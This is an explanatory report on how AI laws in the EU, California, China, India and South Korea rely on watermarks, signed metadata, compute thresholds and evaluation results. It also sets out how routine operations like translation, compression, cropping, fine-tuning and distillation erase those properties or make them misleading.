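# AI regulations that depend on technical properties ordinary processing can destroy

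## Why do AI laws rely on technical properties, and which ordinary operations destroy them?

Many laws on artificial intelligence attach duties to something an engineer can measure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires companies to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and it places extra duties on makers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Other rules depend on test results, or on whether a modified model still counts as the one its maker documented. But people constantly alter files and models for reasons unrelated to the law, such as to save money, fit a screen, or reach readers in another language. Some of these changes remove the property on which a duty depends, while others leave the property in place but change the thing it indicates.

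In 2026, the EU-based developer of a small computer game that uses Google's Gemini models to write its scenes asked on Google's developer forum whether the models' text carries a watermark. A watermark is an imperceptible signal in the content itself that a matching detector can find. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires a machine-readable mark on such text, and the developer hoped to rely on Google's. In the thread, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a respondent first answered no but, after checking with the team, said that the text does carry SynthID, Google's watermark.

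Suppose a fan pastes one of these scenes into a machine translator and posts the Tamil version. SynthID adjusts the probability of each next token (a word or piece of a word) while the model writes, so that the finished text holds a statistical pattern. Translation replaces the words that hold this pattern, and Google DeepMind warned in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) that it can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. The translation service doesn't have to add a new mark, because the European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 (2026) count AI translation among the minor alterations that need none. Tamil readers may therefore get a machine-written text that no detector recognises, even though the developer used a marked source, the translation service stayed within an exemption, and the fan only wanted to share a story.

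Measurements on other watermarks suggest that the loss can be severe. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (2024) found that three existing methods weakened across languages, and introduced a sturdier one, X-SIR. In *Is Multilingual LLM Watermarking Truly Multilingual?*, Mohamed and Gubri (2025) put English texts with the X-SIR watermark through Google Translate. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, it caught 21% of the watermarked texts in Dutch, the best of 17 languages, and 5% in Tamil, the worst. Their own detector, which first translates a suspect text back, recovers much of the signal. That comparison did not include SynthID, but Han, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* that translating a text into another language and back can significantly degrade its detection too.

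### Why legislators choose measurable properties

Legislators care about whether a text deceives its readers, or whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Both are hard to observe, and the harm may have happened by the time anyone can observe them. So drafters often use a proxy, which is something easy to measure that stands in for what the rule is about. A proxy that decides whether a legal duty applies is the rule's trigger.

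The best-developed argument for this approach concerns training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compute appeals to regulators because it is an objective number they can compare across different hardware. Developers estimate it when they plan a training run, so they know before the run ends whether they will cross a legal threshold. Outsiders can check it afterwards, for instance from the chip-hours that cloud companies already record for billing. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so universities and small firms stay below the threshold.

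Testing what a model can do would address the actual concern more directly than measuring compute, but evaluators can only do this reliably once the model exists, which is too late for a duty that should apply during training. They also have no standard method, so two competent teams may disagree about the same model, and a small disagreement could decide whether the law applies. Thorough testing is also slow and expensive. The article concludes that regulators should use compute as a first filter to select models for closer scrutiny, and that they need the power to update that filter.

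Marks in content also suit regulation because they offer certainty and are easy to check. A detector with the right key can look for a known signal. Without such a signal, software has to infer machine authorship from the content alone. The European Commission's (2026) Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content, a voluntary guide to compliance, records that this kind of forensic detection was not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements.

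Legislators give up accuracy in return. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares possible triggers for regulating companies that modify someone else's model. A company's revenue or headcount is relatively easy to measure but a poor proxy for risk. The amount of data used in the modification may track risk better, but a rule based on it would miss small datasets that make a model more dangerous and changes that involve no new data. These weaknesses exist from the day the rule takes effect, and ordinary processing adds others after the company has marked the file, counted the compute or run the test.

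### The ordinary operations

A routine transformation is a change to a model or its output for ordinary reasons such as cost, format, language or specialisation, with no aim of escaping a rule. Five of them matter most for content:

- Compression shrinks a file, often by discarding detail that people barely notice. Websites and messaging services do it to save storage and bandwidth.
- Cropping cuts away part of an image, a clip or a text so that the rest fits a layout or leaves out what is irrelevant.
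- A format change saves the same content as another type of file, usually because the recipient's software needs it. Copying text out of a document and into a chat window has a similar effect.
- Paraphrase puts a text into other words while keeping its meaning, for the sake of tone, length or clarity.
- Translation carries a text into another language for new readers.

Which of these operations damage a mark depends on where the mark is stored. Signed metadata is information about origin that is attached to a file and protected by a digital signature. It is lost when the content is converted to a format that has no place for it, such as plain text. A watermark is part of the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, so it can survive the loss of the metadata, but anything that alters the content can damage it.

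Models undergo a different set of changes, mostly to their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds.

- Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes so that it handles medical language better.
- Distillation trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The usual aim is a smaller model that keeps much of the teacher's ability and costs less to run.
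- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware.
- Pruning removes weights, or whole components, that contribute little to the results. It too makes a model smaller and faster.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them, in the hope of getting the skills of each without another full training run.

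Companies would have strong commercial reasons to use several of these operations even if no AI law existed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that a widely used model can use far more computation answering its users than it did in training. Distillation, quantization and pruning all reduce the cost of running a model, sometimes with no loss of performance.

### Three kinds of failure

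The Tamil scene is a case of erasure, meaning that the text had the property and lost it. Erasure is hard to notice from the outside because a text that has lost its mark and a text that never had one both test negative. A text can also test negative while its mark is intact. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) reports one combination of watermark and model in which the detector caught none of the marked texts in any of eleven languages, even though a marked text outscored an unmarked one about 99% of the time. The score needed for a positive result was too high, and setting it separately for each language raised the detection rate to 80%.

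Decoupling is a different problem, in which the property stays fixed while what it stands for changes. Quantizing or pruning a model does not alter its training compute, and fine-tuning adds only a little, but the changes in ability can be large. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that many improvements made after the main training run raise ability as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Distillation can widen the gap further, since the student model has a small compute figure but gets some of its abilities from a teacher trained with much more compute. Training compute can also overstate ability, since a heavily pruned model may be weak and still have the compute figure of a strong one.

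An evaluation score may be accurate but out of date. If a company tests a model, fine-tunes it and releases the result, the score describes the version before fine-tuning, which people may no longer use. Some alterations only make the same computations run more efficiently, according to *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The model then behaves as before, so the old score presumably still holds. But in general nobody can work out the effects of fine-tuning before seeing the new data, and the researchers doubt that techniques for bounding those effects in advance will arrive soon.

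Pacchiardi and colleagues also see no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They propose either testing the altered model and comparing its behaviour with the original's, or estimating the difference from proxies such as the compute or data used to change it. The second option takes less work, but the proxy can again decouple from the actual change in behaviour, because a small modification can have a large effect. The European Commission's one-third rule, which compares the compute spent on a modification with that spent on the original model, has this weakness.

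The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Someone can mark a file again after erasure or repeat a stale test, but recounting the compute does not fix decoupling, because the original count was correct. The table below gives examples.

| Legal property | Example law | Operation that breaks it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark in text | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Translation, paraphrase | Erasure |
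| Watermark in images, audio or video | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Compression, cropping | Erasure |
| Metadata label | China's 2025 labelling measures | Format change | Erasure |
| Training compute | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Fine-tuning, distillation | Decoupling |
| Compute spent on a modification | EU AI Act, one-third rule | Fine-tuning, merging | Decoupling |
| Evaluation result | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Fine-tuning, quantization, pruning | Stale measurement |

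### Routine change and deliberate evasion

People who want to escape a rule can also use any of these operations, and watermark researchers mostly have such people in mind. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* presents translation as a way of removing a watermark. Mohamed and Gubri call it an attack, although they add that it is "the natural threat in multilingual deployment", because AI-generated text often spreads between language communities this way. Google Translate does the same damage to a watermark whatever the user's motive, so a study of an "attack" is good evidence about routine use whenever the attack consists of something ordinary people do.

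Resistance to evasion should be measured by the worst detection score, because an evader can pick the language in which detection works worst, which was Tamil in the X-SIR test. Routine loss depends instead on an average over the languages and tools that people use, since a publisher translates into whatever language its readers speak.

A rule that deters deliberate evasion can still fail when ordinary processing destroys the property it relies on. Companies that sign the European Commission's Code of Practice agree to prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata marks, with an exception for legitimate processing in good faith. This prohibition covers someone who strips a label to pass off a fake as genuine, but not an editor whose software drops the label when saving a picture in another format. It would be odd to punish the editor. Compute thresholds have a similar gap. *The Role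 of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that developers of the most advanced models would find a threshold hard to evade, since using less compute generally means building a weaker model. That seems right for a company training from scratch. The argument is less reassuring when a company distils an existing model to save money and ends up with a capable student model below the threshold, without intending to evade it.

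A mark can also survive everyday handling but fail when someone deliberately tries to remove it. Google DeepMind reports that its text watermark performs well after cropping, a few changed words or mild paraphrase, but is not built to directly stop motivated adversaries. For this reason, the Code of Practice treats ordinary processing and deliberate removal separately. Signatories are to make their marks robust to "typical processing operations", including recompression, cropping, screenshots and translation cycles, and to assess the marks' resistance to malicious behaviour against plausible real-world threats.

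Enforcement also differs, because a regulator who catches an evader can penalise them, which may deter others. When translation removes a mark, there is usually no wrongdoer to deter, so a legislator who wants to prevent the loss has to require a sturdier mark or place a new duty on whoever makes the change.

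## What must a legally required AI mark survive?

The European Union relies mainly on requiring robust marks. Article 50(2) of the AI Act applies to providers, the companies or people who develop a generative AI system and offer it under their own name. They must mark the system's synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make the marks detectable. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". How strict the requirement is depends on the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

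The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 explain these words, although the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Effectiveness is about whether people can use the solution to recognise AI content, and interoperability is about whether detection works across different companies' systems. Reliability is accuracy under normal conditions, while robustness is accuracy under varying conditions, including "common alterations and adversarial attacks". A watermark can therefore be reliable but not robust if a detector finds it every time in a fresh file but misses it after someone posts the file to a website.

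The guidelines treat technical feasibility as objective, so a small company cannot plead that it lacks the engineers. But no company has to use a method that is not yet developed or available on the market. The state of the art means accepted good practice and excludes experimental research. If a research paper describes a watermark that survives translation, the watermark therefore creates no duty for providers until it is mature enough for ordinary products. They would then have to consider it, because they must keep adapting their solutions as the technology improves.

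Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to bring systems placed on the market before that date into compliance. Nobody has to mark content generated before August. A provider that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two.

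### Two layers of marking, or one

Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues set out more detailed requirements in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the Commission published in June 2026. The code is voluntary, and signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. But if a code is judged adequate, the guidelines expect providers that do not sign it to show by other means that they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's.

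Signatories must apply both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to audio, images, video and "containerised" text, such as the text in a PDF or Word file. The drafters chose both because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. A screenshot, for instance, drops the metadata but may leave the watermark readable.

Free-form text, meaning characters with no file structure around them, cannot carry metadata. The Code accepts a watermark alone for it, so text in a chat window has no other mark if editing damages the watermark. The same is true of a paragraph copied out of a marked PDF, because the file's metadata is not copied with it.

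Under the Code, text shorter than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark. The drafters judged that the methods available in June 2026 could mark texts of 200 tokens with at least basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall. Longer free-form text needs a watermark even where detection remains uncertain. Because of that uncertainty, a provider may restrict its text detector to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers. The threshold determines which outputs a provider must mark, but it doesn't ensure that excerpts from them can be detected. If a reader quotes three sentences from a marked answer of 1,000 tokens, the quotation may be too short for the detector even though the provider has complied with the Code.

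Fingerprinting and logging avoid the problem of damage to the file because the provider keeps the evidence on its own servers. Fingerprinting reduces each output to a compact description that the provider can look up later, even if someone has altered the content. Logging stores the output word for word. Signatories may add either technique, but the Code does not accept them as sufficient on their own, and it notes concerns about privacy, security, cost and scale. A verbatim log of an English text is also little help in recognising its Tamil translation. Recital 133 of the Act, however, includes logging and fingerprints among the possible techniques, so a company that has not signed the Code could try to show that they are enough.

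A surviving watermark is useful only to someone who knows which detector to try. Once the metadata is gone, a picture may contain nothing to indicate which company's system made it. Signatories must therefore make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027. They can use a common access method that routes queries to the right detector, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content to identify the detector, join a shared detection service, or offer something comparable. Their choice must not weaken their other watermarks.

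### The list of operations in Measure 3.3

Measure 3.3 of the Code divides the "typical processing operations" that marks must withstand into three groups:

- In-place modifications change the values in a file but leave everything where it was. The examples include compression, added noise, filtering, screenshots, a change of file format, and the replacement of individual words.
- Desynchronisation moves things around, so that a detector no longer finds the signal where it expects it. Cropping, scaling, rotating and mirroring do this to images, and time stretching does it to sound. For text, the Code puts paraphrasing, inserted or deleted characters and "translation cycles" in this group.
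- The "analogue hole" covers content that leaves the digital world and returns. Someone prints a page and scans it, records a loudspeaker, or films a screen.

Detection must also withstand local changes, such as a face that a user has blurred for privacy before submitting the picture.

The list is broad, and a provider whose marks survived all of it would have solved most of the problem of routine loss. But the list leaves out the one-way translation that produced the Tamil version, since a "translation cycle" most naturally means translating a text into another language and back. Because the list is open-ended, an authority could still treat one-way translation as a typical operation, but a provider that tests only round trips has followed the words of the measure.

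The larger difficulty is that Bontcheva and colleagues do not define a passing standard. They acknowledge in Measure 3.3 that how much each operation distorts content depends on its settings, but they specify no settings. One company could test light compression and a 5% crop, while a competitor tests heavy compression and a crop that removes half the picture. Both could report that their marks survive compression and cropping. Bontcheva and colleagues also set no required detection rate or maximum false alarm rate. Signatories must show "low error rates" on varied samples, and their solutions must maintain "intended performance levels", which in practice the provider chooses.

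Measure 4.2 lets signatories test against internal benchmarks and industry best practice until recognised benchmarks emerge, particularly ones that the EU's AI Office has endorsed. They must test before they put a system on the market and regularly afterwards, under conditions that represent real use. A company that builds on someone else's model may rely on the model maker's test results.

There are reasons to leave out numerical thresholds. One that suits photographs makes little sense for short texts, and one fixed in June 2026 might soon be too easy, or might have been impossible to meet for some content from the start. But without them, each company can set the test its own marks must pass. The main safeguard is that national authorities can ask for a signatory's documentation and for access to its marking and detection tools. An authority with enough technical staff could compress,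 crop and translate the outputs itself and compare the results across companies.

Signatories are also to meet the requirements with all their marks combined, so a picture that has lost its metadata can still pass because of its watermark. For free-form text, the combined result is the same as the watermark's result.

### The exception for standard editing

A company whose AI tool translates another company's marked text need not add a new mark. Article 50(2) exempts systems to the extent that they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's guidelines explain these exemptions in paragraphs 89 to 92 and give one list of examples for both, including AI translation of text, format conversion, technical compression, rescaling of video and minor cropping. Summaries still need a mark, as do paraphrases that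 change a text's style, structure and meaning.

Measure 3.3 also lists most of these exempt operations among the things that can distort a mark. The first provider therefore has to prepare for cropping, for example, even though the same crop creates no obligation for the second provider.

One objection to this reading is that the Tamil text is still AI-generated, whoever translated it, and so should carry a mark. Paragraph 59 of the guidelines gives this some support, since it applies the idea of manipulation to existing content "whether synthetic or not". But the same paragraph applies the duty to altered content only when the alteration goes beyond standard editing, and the exceptions don't distinguish between human-written and machine-written input. The maker of the original text also cannot mark a translation it never sees.

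A better objection is that translation doesn't fit well under the exception for standard editing. Paragraph 90 describes such editing as work that "does not involve generating new content", but a language model that translates a story writes every word of the new version. Translation fits better under the exception for systems that leave the meaning substantially unchanged. Under paragraph 91, that exception depends on the case, and the relevant factors include meaning, style and intent. A faithful translation is therefore exempt, but an adaptation that rewrites an advertisement for a new market may not be. The guidelines likewise exempt only minor cropping, and cutting a person out of a photograph could change what it shows.

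The strongest answer to the objection that the guidelines leave a gap is in paragraphs 79 to 83, which keep the original provider responsible for making its mark robust, including against common alterations. The Commission's scheme is coherent if the first mark survives the translation, because the second company then doesn't need to add another.

The marking requirement fails where no available watermark survives an exempt operation. If a company translates AI-generated text, for example, the original provider can answer that a sturdier mark is not technically feasible, and the translation company can answer that its tool is exempt. Both are right, and the reader gets an unmarked text. Because the gap exists only where watermarks don't survive, it is narrower than the list of exempt operations suggests. It should be small for light compression of images, if good watermarks survive it, and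 wide for translation of text.

The exception still has a sound purpose. Without it, machine translations of a human-written novel would test positive, and so would a letter whose author had used an AI grammar checker. A mark would then be weak evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote the original. A narrower rule could require editing tools to check the input for a mark and renew any they find in the output, which would leave human work unmarked. The tools would have to recognise other companies' watermarks, which the Code's interoperability deadline might eventually make practical.

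No such rule could cover all of the damage, because the Act regulates AI systems, and much of the software that compresses, resizes and converts files uses no AI.

### Who has to preserve a mark in the EU?

Measure 1.2 of the Code contains a limited version of that renewal rule. When a signatory's system transforms marked content, the signatory must make best efforts to keep the existing metadata marks, as far as this is feasible and open standards make the marks recognisable. The signatory may change or replace them where good-faith processing makes this necessary to keep the information accurate. This allowance is sensible because a digital signature made for one version of a file no longer matches an edited version.

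The duty covers only metadata. No equivalent sentence requires a signatory to look for a watermark in the input or to restore it. Measure 1.2 therefore preserves no mark in text pasted into a translation tool, because that text arrives without metadata.

Signatories ban deliberate removal of the marks in their terms of use, but this does not make them responsible for whether users obey. Developers of open-source systems need only mention deliberate removal in their documentation. A separate clause bars signatories from offering or advertising tools whose purpose is to circumvent the marks. It does not cover ordinary image compressors, because they have a different purpose.

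Online platforms handle much of this content after it leaves the provider, and they have the lightest obligations. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms and broadcasters to preserve marks, but does not hold them liable under the AI Act when they only pass on other people's content. The Code also only encourages signatories that run a platform or search engine to keep metadata marks. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce certain risks from synthetic content. That could give them a reason to keep marks, but it is not a rule against removing them.

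Article 50(4) adds a safeguard that does not depend on machine-readable marks. Those who use an AI system professionally must visibly disclose deep fakes, as well as AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This safeguard would not help with the game scene, which is fiction that a fan shares for fun.

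### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as SB 942 and has amended it twice since. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms. SB 1000 then rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect on 30 September 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes. SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California.

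These companies must put a "latent disclosure" in images, video and audio that their systems create or alter. Under the text of SB 1000 published by CalMatters (2026), the disclosure must include a unique identifier and identify the company, the system and its version, the time of creation or alteration, and whether the system created or altered the content. The company can supply all this through a link to a permanent website, which would allow a watermark that holds only a short code. California's duty does not cover plain text, but the European rules do. The chairs of the EU Code's marking group nevertheless called the European rules "aligned" with California's, in a statement quoted in the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

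To the extent technically feasible, the disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with". This sounds stricter than the EU's "robust". The phrase should cover routine loss, even though it suggests deliberate removal, because a mark that disappears when a user saves the file in another format is easy to remove. However, the Act does not list operations to test. It mentions resilience against "common transformations" only in the legislature's opening findings, which explain the law's purpose and create no separate duty.

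In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), an analysis of a June version of the bill, the bill's author acknowledged that some marking methods could not yet withstand file compression or conversion. SB 1000 also requires the disclosure to comply or interoperate with widely recognised industry standards, but the drafters of the EU Code found in June 2026 that such standards existed for signed metadata and not yet for other marks. A company may therefore have to choose between a standard mark that is easily lost and a durable one that few outsiders can read, or combine the two as in Europe.

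California also has an exception for standard editing. A company need not add a disclosure when its system makes only a "minor modification", which the Act defines by a closed list that includes cropping, resizing, format conversion, colour changes and noise removal. The list is easier to apply than the EU's case-by-case assessment but cruder, because any crop counts as minor, however much it removes. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which otherwise welcomed the bill, objected that such changes would go unrecorded in the information about a file's origin.

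California goes further than the EU on preservation. A 2025 provision from the California Legislature bars platforms with more than two million monthly users from "knowingly" stripping origin data or digital signatures that follow widely adopted specifications, to the extent that keeping them is technically feasible. The rule applies from 1 January 2027 and addresses one of the most common routine losses. A platform whose upload software deletes all metadata to save space presumably does so knowingly, because its engineers chose that setting. It is less clear whether a platform "strips" a watermark that its video compression incidentally weakens. The provision might not cover a company's private watermark if it follows no common specification. Smaller websites and photo editors have no such duty. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation.

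### China, India and South Korea

China requires metadata labels as well as labels that people can see or hear. Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires service providers to put an "implicit" label in the metadata of each generated file. According to Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, this label must contain the content's attributes, the provider's name or code and a content number, and the rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. The Measures took effect on 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The standard specifies the form of both kinds of label, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China further regulates AI-generated content*.

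The standard defines file metadata as descriptive data in "a specific encoding format" (translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*). Converting the file to another format can therefore remove the label unless the software copies it over. China's regulator accepted this weakness partly to save money. An official responsible for the rules said they avoid relying solely on complex watermarking so that platforms can choose methods within their technical means, according to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

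When a service lets users download, copy or export content that requires a visible label, the file must contain that label. The letters "AI" in the corner of a picture will usually survive a screenshot or a format change, but cropping can remove them. Platforms also check metadata to decide whether content needs a label, and add their own details when they pass it on, so they help preserve the information. EU law mostly just encourages this. Article 10 forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal the labels, which does not cover a person whose software drops the metadata by default.

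An amendment to India's Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, requires online services that offer tools for making realistic synthetic audio or visual content to label that content prominently. They must also embed "permanent metadata" or another technical means of tracing its origin, including a unique identifier, as far as this is technically feasible. The services may not enable users to modify, suppress or remove the label or the metadata. This restricts the tool that made the content but offers less protection once the file reaches someone else's software. Although the amendment calls the metadata permanent, it doesn't specify which operations the metadata must withstand. Like the EU, India exempts routine good-faith editing, including compression and noise reduction, if it does not materially change the content's meaning.

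South Korea requires the least durability. Article 31 of its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to indicate that generative AI produced an output. For sound, images and video that people could mistake for reality, the notice must be clear enough for users to recognise. The article aims to inform the user of the service, and it neither sets a robustness standard nor bans removing the label. A company can therefore comply by delivering a picture with the notice, even if the notice is lost when the user forwards it.

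| Law | What providers must embed | What it must withstand | Who may not remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Machine-readable mark; under the Code, signed metadata and a watermark, or a watermark alone for free-form text | Common alterations and attacks, as far as feasible; the Code lists operations but no pass mark | Code signatories must try to retain metadata; platforms receive only encouragement |
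| California AI Transparency Act | Latent disclosure in images, video and audio | Must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as feasible; no list of operations | Large platforms may not knowingly strip standard origin data from 1 January 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | Metadata label, with a visible or audible label for many services; watermark encouraged | No list of operations in the Measures | Nobody may remove labels maliciously |
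| India's amended IT Rules | Prominent label, and permanent metadata or a similar technique, as far as feasible | Called permanent, but no test | Services that offer the creation tools may not enable removal |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Notice that AI generated the output | No standard in Article 31 | No ban in Article 31 |

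## Do marks in images, audio and video survive ordinary handling?

Signed metadata usually disappears when someone posts a picture or video on social media. The best image watermarks survive most everyday edits, but many others don't survive cropping or rotation. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must use both metadata and watermarks, which helps most when whatever destroys one leaves the other intact.

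### How signed metadata works, and why files lose it

The best-known standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The EU Code names no standard, but IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits the Code's description. Its basic unit is the manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. An image generator adds one in four steps:

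1. It writes the statements, for example that a named AI system produced the picture on a certain date.
2. It computes a hash of the picture data, which is a short code that almost certainly changes if even one bit of the data changes.
3. It puts the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the company.
4. It stores the manifest in the same file as the picture.

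The checking program recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the manifest, and uses the certificate to check the signature. If someone has altered the pixels or the statements, one of these checks fails. But the hash leaves out part of the file, called the exclusion range, and *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises the standard because changes there go undetected. A successful check doesn't prove that the picture is truthful. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that judging that depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

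These checks can detect a damaged manifest but not a missing one. A screenshot copies only the colours on the screen into a new file, so it leaves out the manifest. Re-encoding software turns the file into pixels, compresses them again and writes a new file, which lacks the manifest unless the developers have made the software copy it. The recompressed data also has a different hash, so even a copied manifest would no longer match and the software would have to sign a new one.

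Social media platforms re-encode many uploads and often delete their metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025). The resulting picture file looks normal and shows no sign that it ever had a manifest. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) observe in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a missing manifest could be grounds for suspicion only if people attached manifests to all content, including photographs taken by people.

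### How a watermark works

Susser and colleagues say that a signature should break when the content changes, while an AI watermark should survive. Google's system for images uses two neural networks to achieve this. The encoder slightly alters the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder scores how likely any picture is to contain the mark.

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain that training includes edits of the kind the mark should survive. In simplified form, the engineers look for an encoder f and a decoder g that minimise the average of

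ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, τ is a randomly chosen edit such as compression, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term applies the penalty when the decoder misses a mark after the edit, and the second applies it when the decoder detects a mark in an unmarked picture. The condition keeps the visible change, d, below a limit, ε. Lowering that limit makes the watermark harder to see, but also makes it easier for an edit to destroy. The engineers also have to decide which edits to include, and a watermark may not survive one they left out.

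Detection is statistical, so someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a watermark holds 100 bits. In an unmarked picture, the decoder reads more or less random bits, and about 50 match the expected message by chance. If the detector requires 66 matches, fewer than one unmarked picture in 1,000 will produce a false positive. A marked picture will still test positive if handling has corrupted up to 34 bits. Lowering the false-positive rate to one in 10,000 requires 69 matches, which reduces the number of corrupted bits the detector can tolerate to 31.

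Real bits don't behave exactly like coin tosses, so Gowal and colleagues set their thresholds using actual pictures. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for one watermark and found only slight differences at false-positive rates of 1% or less.

Just as image watermarks make invisible changes to pixels, audio watermarks make inaudible changes to sound. An encoder can watermark a video by marking individual frames. Google had used SynthID-Image on more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025.

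### Why moving pixels does more damage than adding noise

One simple watermark raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel in a picture by one level out of 256, following a secret random pattern of +1s and −1s. To find the mark, a detector multiplies each pixel's brightness by the pattern's value at that position and adds up the results. The mark adds one to this total at every pixel, which comes to 262,144 for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The picture's own detail raises and lowers the total at random, so its effects largely cancel out over that many pixels.

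If the detail has a standard deviation of 50 levels, the total for a marked picture is still about ten standard deviations above the average for unmarked ones. Adding enough noise to double the 50 levels to 100 reduces the gap to about five standard deviations, which is plenty for reliable detection.

Cropping a single column of pixels from the left edge moves every remaining pixel one place, so the detector multiplies each one by the value meant for its neighbour. Neighbouring values in the pattern are unrelated, so the contributions of the marked pixels cancel out too and the total drops to around zero. Nearly all of the watermark is still in the picture, and a detector that corrected for the shift could recover it. Resizing and rotation are worse because they move different pixels by different amounts, which leaves many more possible alignments to try. Stretching a sound recording in time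 causes the same problem, since each sample ends up further from its expected position than the one before.

Compression can damage a watermark without moving any pixels. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) explains that JPEG, the most common format for photographs, discards the faint, fine detail where a designer can hide a mark least visibly. A mark that survives compression therefore tends to be easier to see.

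### Detection rates after ordinary edits

Modern watermarks use less rigid patterns but have shown the same weakness in tests. Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, with seven published alternatives. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common edits at random strengths. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the strongest versions of the edits. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures that SynthID-O and three of the alternatives then detected, rounded to whole numbers.

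| Type of edit | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Reduced quality | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour changes | 100% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial changes | 100% | 84% | 68% | 25% |
| Combinations | 100% | 96% | 85% | 50% |
| Combinations at full strength | 98% | 56% | 31% | 27% |

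All seven alternatives detected at least 92% of the marked pictures after noise, but they detected between 25% and 84% after spatial changes. Combinations of changes are probably closest to real life, because a person may crop a picture, apply a filter and then upload it to a site that compresses it.

SynthID-O's results suggest that a watermark can survive nearly all ordinary edits without becoming noticeable. But Google tested its own product, using edits that its own engineers had selected and tuned. The independent benchmark of 32 watermarks by Abud and colleagues doesn't include SynthID, so it can't confirm Google's figures.

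The benchmark by Abud and colleagues supports the general pattern. It used 1,000 pictures from each of two collections and set the false-positive rate at 0.01%, ten times stricter than Google's. Many modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blur, brightness changes and small crops. Of the traditional edits, rotation by 30 degrees did the most damage, and cropping was also among the most destructive. Watermarks with a built-in way to realign the picture survived rotation better, as the simple example would predict. Deliberate attempts to remove a watermark can do more damage than ordinary editing, and no method in the benchmark survived every test.

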